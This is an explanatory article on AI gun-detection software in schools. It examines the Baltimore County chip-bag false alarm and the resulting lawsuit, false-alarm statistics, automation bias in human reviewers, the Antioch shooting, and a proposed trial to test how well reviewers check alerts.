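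The company and the inspector general explain the software's mistake differently. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general wrote that the software had not detected a chip bag as a threat, and that the alert was based on "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". Investigators described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond Allen's fingers, at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. Allen told a local television station that he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out" (Tom's Hardware, *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*, 2025).

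The two accounts may be compatible. Matthews writes that the inspector general blamed a combination of the hand movements, the object's position and its reflective properties, and the bag's shininess is one of those properties. The emphasis on the hand fits the evidence that body pose can help a detector find guns and also cause false alarms. But the published accounts describe no experiment that would show which cue mattered. Someone could film the same gesture with an empty hand, a dull paper bag and the Doritos bag, and compare the scores. If the empty hand also scored highly, training the software on chip bags would not fix the problem.

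A classifier that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, as AlgorithmWatch showed by changing only the colour of the hand in the thermometer picture. The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias because the software looks for objects and does not consider race or gender, but that reason is not enough to rule out bias. To check for it, investigators would need to count false alarms by group and compare them with how often the cameras film each group. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which an audit of the software cannot answer.

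### The lawsuit

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal and police officers. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that the software gave the object a 90% probability of being a firearm. WMAR also reports allegations that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns. The allegation about the principal conflicts with the inspector general's account if "overrode" means that she knew about the cancellation.

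No court has ruled on this. The students want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. Omnilert has apologised for what they went through, but says that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". It said earlier, as quoted in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that its involvement ended when the alert was marked as resolved and that the system had "operated as designed". If so, the design let a cancelled alert still look live to someone who had zoomed in on the picture.

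### The two filters in Baltimore County

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of alerts were false, a figure that The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* gives as 99%. This simplifies the inspector general's findings. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts the monitoring system forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police.

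For every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four led to a call that the inspector general considered necessary. Omnilert's reviewers presumably filtered out many of the rest, but Matthews does not say how many were filtered out automatically.

This differs from a 99% error rate for three reasons. An alert can be correct and still not need the police, such as when staff can deal with a replica gun themselves. The 1% also covers only alerts that had already passed the first filter, so it doesn't measure the software alone. The software would look worse by the same standard, since fewer than 0.04% of its flags needed the police. Finally, the share of alerts that are false is not the false-alarm rate.

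Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he meant forwarded alerts, and these are 4% of the software's flags, the software flags about 300 objects a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each camera would produce a flag about once a month. This rough calculation suggests that errors are rare for a camera that films people all day, even though nearly all the flags are errors.

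The same figures suggest that reviewers seldom see a real threat. At the first filter, fewer than one flag in 2,500 needed the police, which in this county would mean less than one such flag a week. At the second filter, fewer than one in 100 did. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets when targets appeared one time in 100. The comparison is imperfect because their task was harder in other ways and Omnilert's staff also handle alerts from other districts.

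The 96% is therefore evidence that the first filter removes many false alarms, but not that it keeps images of real guns. A reviewer who rejected every image without looking would have filtered out 100%. To judge the filter, a buyer would need to know how many of the discarded images showed guns, and nobody has published that number.

### Sharing the software's mistake

Reviewers' mistakes, like a detector's errors in successive video frames, are not all independent. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 4% of the software's false alarms. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve 0.16% of the false alarms. But suppose half of the images that fool the first reviewer would fool anyone. The second reviewer would then approve those too, so at least 2% of the false alarms would get past both. That is more than 12 times as many, even though each reviewer still approves only 4%.

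People who review alerts are likely to share the classifier's mistakes. The software flags an image because something in it looks like a gun, then enlarges the part that looks most like one. The reviewer sees a few blurred pixels without most of the scene that would explain them. If those pixels contain too little information to tell a bag from a pistol, the reviewer can't tell either.

Knowing what the software decided can also sway people. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. Reading mammograms differs from monitoring camera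 footage, but these were specialists doing their usual kind of work, so a monitoring worker who is told that an object has a 90% probability of being a gun could well be swayed just as easily.

The clarinet in the title of Jacobs' article may be an example of a shared mistake. In December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, the company's reviewers approved the alert, and the school went into lockdown. The student was wearing a military-style costume and carrying a clarinet as if it were a rifle. ZeroEyes denied making an error and argued that sending the alert was better than not sending it.

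That defence is reasonable if the reviewers could not rule out a rifle, since missing one would be much worse than a lockdown. But it also implies that the human check added little, because the pose and costume suggested a gun to the reviewers as well as to the software.

### What video or a second camera adds

To catch the software's mistakes, a reviewer needs evidence other than the image the software used. Suppose that 1% of forwarded alerts show a real gun, so the odds are 1 to 99. A second camera films the object from the side. From that angle, 90% of the real guns look like guns, and so do 10% of the harmless objects that triggered alerts. If the object looks like a gun from the side, the odds that it is one are nine times higher, at 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. If it does not, they fall to 1 to 891. Enlarging the first image leaves the odds at about 1 to 99, because a bag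 that looks like a gun in the original image will usually still look like one in the enlargement.

Video can help in the same way. A pistol keeps its shape as the hand turns, while a bag crumples, and a few seconds of footage may show the student eating from it. Omnilert's notifications can already include video, but the principal at Kenwood watched it and still called for help. She also lacked independent information of another kind, because she did not know that three people with more training had looked at the same alert and cancelled it.

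A person at the scene can often confirm or rule out a weapon faster than any camera can. Someone already near the picnic tables could have seen that the students were eating. But sending an unarmed employee towards a possible gunman is dangerous, so schools cannot rely on in-person checks for every alert.

### Antioch: no picture to review

Reviewers had no chance to help in the Antioch shooting of January 2025. The student fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark. Omnilert says that no camera running its detection had the gun in view, and the school district also blamed the cameras' positions, as Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports.

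If that is right, the problem was camera coverage. No classifier misjudged a picture of the gun, so neither more training data nor better reviewers would have helped. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every eligible camera, which would improve coverage but also give reviewers more alerts to check.

In May 2026, a student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that the system was operating but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection. No court has established these claims. Footage from the cameras that were running detection would show whether the gun appeared in front of them. Even with perfect detection, 17 seconds would leave reviewers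 and police very little time to act after the first shot.

### A trial of the human check

Kenwood and Oviedo made the news because reviewers or staff let false alarms through. Alerts that reviewers correctly dismissed did not make the news, and a gun that they wrongly dismissed might never be discovered, so such cases cannot show how often reviewers are right. Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that researchers do not yet know how well gun-detection algorithms work in the real world. It is also not yet known how well human reviewers check the alerts.

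A vendor could use recorded footage to test whether reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes, at no risk to students. It would use the same cameras as schools to film actors holding real, unloaded guns, both common and uncommon, as well as phones, drills and clarinets. It would then mix the clips that its software flags with ordinary alerts and send them to reviewers during their normal shifts, making sure that the test clips could not trigger a police response.

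The trial would randomly assign reviewers to three groups. One would see only the enlarged still, another the still and ten seconds of video, and the third the still and a view from a second camera. Half of each group would also see the software's score. If recall and false alarms were the same with and without the score, the score would not be what misleads reviewers. If reviewers with video made fewer mistakes than those with only the still, the extra mistakes would come from relying on the still.

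Guns would have to be rare in the trial, because people behave differently when they expect to find one. With one gun per 1,000 alerts, each group would need 300,000 alerts to include 300 guns. At ten seconds per alert, that is about 830 hours of work per group, or 2,500 hours for all three groups, which is about a week's work for 60 full-time reviewers. A shorter run with one gun in ten alerts would show how much of the loss comes from rarity. Vendors already have most of the material for the trial, since their software produces harmless alerts every day.
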